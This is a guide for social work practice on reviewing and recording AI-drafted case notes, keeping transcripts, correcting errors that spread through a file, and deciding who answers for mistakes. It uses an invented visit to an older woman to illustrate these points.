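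A review entry is a short note, kept with the assessment, of what the worker did to the draft. Eight items seem worth including, though only some are based on a rule. Local rules such as Wakefield Council's *Recording and keeping records* apply to any record, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Wakefield staff must distinguish facts from opinions, judgements and decisions, give reasons for their opinions, and separate first-hand information from what others told them.

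| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| The tool, and what the worker used it for | Proposal |
| The source the worker checked the draft against | Proposal |
| The reviewer's name and the date | Proposal for the review itself; Wakefield Council requires both on handwritten records |
| What the worker checked | Proposal |
| Corrections that could affect a decision | Proposal |
| What the worker didn't check | Proposal |
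| Which conclusions are the practitioner's, and why | Follows from Social Work England's standard on explaining decisions |
| The person's own corrections | People have a legal right to correction; noting it here is a proposal |

A council can make any of the proposals compulsory. The Department for Education's November guidance is non-statutory, so local policy will probably decide most of this. The item on conclusions also responds to the worry among Lacey's contributors that some tools make it unclear who reached which conclusion.

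Naming the source matters because an AI-drafted note can come from the worker's memory rather than a recording of the visit. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that when somebody doesn't want to be recorded, some social workers speak their notes into the tool while driving to or from the visit. Such a note can look like any other AI-drafted note, so a later reader could easily mistake a quotation in it for the person's exact words.

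This is a model entry for the invented visit to Mrs Doyle.

> Beam Notes drafted this assessment from my visit on 3 December 2026. On 4 December I checked all of it against the transcript and my notes, but I didn't play the recording. I corrected the draft to say that the power of attorney covers only money, the care home stay is not agreed, the day centre was not missed, and I am the one who rings the surgery. I added that Martin takes Mrs Doyle's phone at night. The conclusion about calling for help is mine. Mrs Doyle heard the assessment read and said her dizziness began with a new tablet. R. Khan, social worker.

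And this is a poor one.

> AI notes checked.

The poor entry doesn't show whether the worker spent an hour checking the draft or no time at all. Suppose that in 2028 Martin insists he has always had authority over decisions about his mother's health, and that the assessment is wrong to mention only money. The model entry shows that the worker checked this point, found an error in the draft and corrected it from the transcript. With the poor entry, nobody could tell whether "money only" was the worker's correction or the software's mistake. The model entry also records that nobody played the recording, so readers know that the transcript could still contain errors.

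A blank space for corrections is a better record of the review than tick-boxes for the eight items, because it is harder to fill in without reading the draft. If a council used tick-boxes, workers could tick them without knowing what the draft says, and the ticks would soon become as uninformative as "AI notes checked". If a worker records no corrections for three months, the manager has a reason to ask whether the tool is unusually good or the worker has stopped reading the drafts.

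If a worker removes an invented reference to suicidal thoughts before sign-off, repeating it in the record of the correction still puts it on the file, where a hurried reader or another AI tool may pick it up. It is safer to write, "I removed a statement about her mental health that had no basis in the transcript." The worker can send the exact wording to whoever manages the tool. If somebody has already acted on the false statement, though, the record has to show what it was.

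A routine meeting needs only a line, such as "Copilot draft, names and actions checked against my notes, R. Khan, 4 December 2026."

### How long to keep the recording

A review entry is the worker's own account, so it can't settle every dispute. The recording or transcript often could, if it still exists. Dumfries and Galloway has the supplier delete transcripts within 90 days, and can request earlier deletion.

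Suppose an English council with the same limit visits Mrs Doyle on 3 December 2026 and refuses her some help on 14 January. The council deletes the transcript on 3 March. She has until mid-April at the latest to ask the High Court to review the decision, and normally a year to complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. For most of that year, anyone settling a dispute about what she said would have to weigh her memory against the worker's text.

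Keeping everything also creates risks and extra work. An hour's recording in somebody's home may include health information, family quarrels and remarks about a neighbour who doesn't know about the recording. Someone could steal it, or staff could send it to the wrong person. People can also ask for copies of their own data, and staff must then work out what they can release about everyone else in the conversation. This access matters because a transcript may be the best evidence a person has that the record misquotes them. But the law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the council can't keep a recording just because it might be useful one day.

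One possible compromise is to count the retention period from the decision instead of the visit. Where an assessment led to a refusal, a safeguarding inquiry or a finding about capacity, the council could keep the transcript until the usual time for complaints had passed, and delete other transcripts on the ordinary schedule. The council would have to justify the longer period. Whatever the period, the council should stop deleting data as soon as somebody starts a dispute or asks for it. It is a criminal offence to destroy data to avoid giving it to someone entitled to it.

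Before the deadline, the worker can copy the most important words into the record, along with the question that prompted them. Morgan pointed out that staff can ask the tool to pull out what a particular person said about a subject. The worker should check the result against the transcript, because it is also AI output. Community Care reported advice to keep taking notes as a safeguard for accuracy, and notes kept in a notebook will also remain available after the supplier's deletion date.

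### Correcting an error that has spread

Deleting a recording does not correct errors in the text already drafted from it. Suppose the worker had missed the mistake about Martin's power of attorney, and by February the claim that he can decide about his mother's health had been copied into her care plan, a hospital referral and the home care agency's file. Correcting only the assessment would leave three wrong copies, and the hospital's could do the most harm if she lost capacity.

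1. The worker corrects the assessment and marks the old sentence as wrong, with the date and the evidence. Erasing it would hide what staff believed when they made their decisions.
2. The worker searches the file for other versions of the claim. "Son has LPA", a common abbreviation for lasting power of attorney, won't turn up in a search for "Martin".
3. The council tells the hospital and the agency, and asks them to confirm that they have changed their copies. The UK GDPR requires it to inform recipients of a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Social Work England's standards also oblige social workers to keep relevant colleagues and agencies informed about risks and the outcomes of assessments.
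4. A manager looks again at any decision that relied on the mistake.
5. The worker tells Mrs Doyle what went wrong and reports the error to whoever manages the tool.

The old copies matter more now that software reads files. If somebody later uploads Mrs Doyle's records to produce a summary, the summary could repeat the mistake from an unmarked copy and cite that copy as its source.

The social worker should report an error in a court statement to the council's lawyer the same day, so that the court gets a correction. Bruff said it is unclear how much weight courts should give to records containing AI errors, compared with records that people wrote. If the error put another person's information on the file and poses a risk to that person, the council generally has 72 hours from discovering it to tell the data protection regulator.

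### Checks above the individual worker

After staff in Dumfries and Galloway edit a note, managers, particularly first-line managers, provide what Morgan calls an extra layer of quality assurance. Morgan would refuse to use a tool that could write directly to the council's case system. Morgan also said the surrounding system must be good enough to prevent staff from becoming complacent as the tools improve.

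The managers check that records are personal to the child or family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". This check should catch stock phrases and cold language, but it is a weaker test of accuracy, because a warm and personal note can still be wrong about which woman fell. It also conflicts with Bruff's wish for decision makers to see more easily where AI has been used. A review entry would help, since the note could read naturally and still disclose the tool.

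To find factual errors, a manager has to compare signed notes with their transcripts before the transcripts are deleted. A small sample is likely to find only common errors. If one signed note in five contains a serious error, a manager who audits ten notes has an 89% chance of finding at least one, assuming the manager spots every error in those notes. If one note in fifty does, the chance is 18%.

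Pooling the results across a council helps. Auditing one note from each of Dumfries and Galloway's 300 regular users should find around six serious errors, even at the lower error rate. At half an hour a note, the audit would take 150 hours. Doing this every month would be close to a full-time job, so once a quarter seems more realistic.

An audit is most useful if it compares the transcript, the tool's draft and the signed note. The worker caught any error that is in the draft but not in the signed note, and missed any that is in both. The supplier needs to know about all the draft's errors, while those that workers missed suggest a problem with training or workload. The comparison is only possible if the council keeps the drafts for as long as the transcripts.

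The council can change its templates. Dumfries and Galloway gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case recording, which Beam used to build the case-note template. If an audit showed that notes made with the template kept leaving out what children wanted, the council could send better examples and repeat the audit.

Morgan said records had become more detailed and accurate since the tool arrived, but gave no audit results. The council's next planned evaluation, after a full year of use, will measure how staff spend their time. Other councils seem to focus on time too. According to Professional Social Work Magazine, one social worker told the Ada Lovelace researchers that team discussions were more often about the time the tool had saved than about quality.

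### Who answers for an error

A reasonable argument supports Ontario's "sole responsibility". Somebody has to answer for each sentence in a record, and the practitioner who signs it has usually met the person, can phone them, and can refuse to sign. If the worker, the council, the supplier and the company that trained the model all shared that duty, each could blame the others, and Mrs Doyle might never get an answer. Social workers mostly seem to accept this. Parker and colleagues found that they assume full responsibility for the tools, and Bruff described this as in keeping with their professional ethics.

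The objection to making social workers answer for the text is that people shouldn't be responsible for what they can't control. A social worker can't test the model, can't see a bias that shows up only across hundreds of summaries, and usually doesn't choose the retention period or set the caseload. Professional Social Work Magazine reports that one manager wanted to test whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, which would also double the drafts to check. Researchers quoted by Eichler warn that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

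Separating who answers for a text from who is to blame for its errors resolves much of this disagreement. The signer can always be the person who explains the text and corrects it, but blame should depend on whether a competent reviewer, with the source and enough time, would have caught the error. Someone who signed "she has agreed to a care home stay" without opening an available transcript deserves some blame, while someone who missed a misheard word after the supplier had deleted the audio deserves very little.

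The council makes the decision and controls the data, so a person harmed by an error would normally complain about the council or sue it. The Ada Lovelace researchers warn of "professional or legal repercussions" for social workers. For an employee, professional repercussions, from the regulator or the employer, are probably more likely than legal ones.

Isabelle Trowler stressed the employer's share of responsibility in the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement. A policy telling staff to check everything covers only part of that share, because the council also picks the tool, trains the staff, sets caseloads and decides which work the tool can't be used for. If caseloads leave no time for review, the council can't fairly treat a signature as proof that a review happened.

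Some councils haven't yet settled the basic rules. Bruff found that some ban the tools in statutory work, while others are keen to use them there. Some police forces ban them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Individual workers have to work out which rules apply. Sutton Council's online procedure, which seems to be a commercial template, contains an instruction for staff to follow local policy, then one for the "customer" to add details of local tools.

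Social Work England's standards also require social workers to clarify where accountability lies for delegated work. This requirement was presumably written with human assistants in mind, but it still gives a social worker good grounds to ask a manager, before using the tool, who is responsible for which kinds of error.

Regulators could clarify the worker's share of responsibility. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a roundtable in May 2026 where participants discussed guidance that would stop problems with AI from becoming fitness-to-practise cases. They also debated whether prescriptive guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. That worry seems misplaced, because the law prescribes the test for mental capacity in some detail and the assessor is still accountable for applying it. Their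 concern that detailed guidance would soon be out of date is more convincing. A short rule, such as "nobody should sign for a check they didn't make", could still apply as the technology changes.

In their *Joint Statement of Intent* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority, ten regulators and 28 registers of health and care practitioners plan shared principles on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more than principles. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, it has called for guidance on using AI transcription tools in statutory processes and formal proceedings, with clear accountability structures, and for regulators to revise their rules on professional ethics.

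Care services in England also answer to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which set out its position in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026). VODG, a group of disability charities, explains that the CQC looks at how providers choose, oversee and monitor AI products but doesn't approve the products themselves. So a provider can't cite the regulator's approval if a tool proves unreliable. In Scotland, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026), a letter issued in August, is addressed to chief executives and other senior leaders, who can change workloads and contracts.

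Suppliers can fix faults that nobody else can, but they are also the hardest to hold to account. Bruff asked whether social workers should bear responsibility for decisions "being made in Silicon Valley", where companies build the models the tools use. Neither Mrs Doyle nor her social worker has a contract with any of those companies. The council has a contract with the supplier, and can use it to require measured error rates, notice before the underlying model changes, and a deadline for fixing faults found in an audit. It could also insist on the right to stop using the tool without penalty if the supplier misses that deadline.
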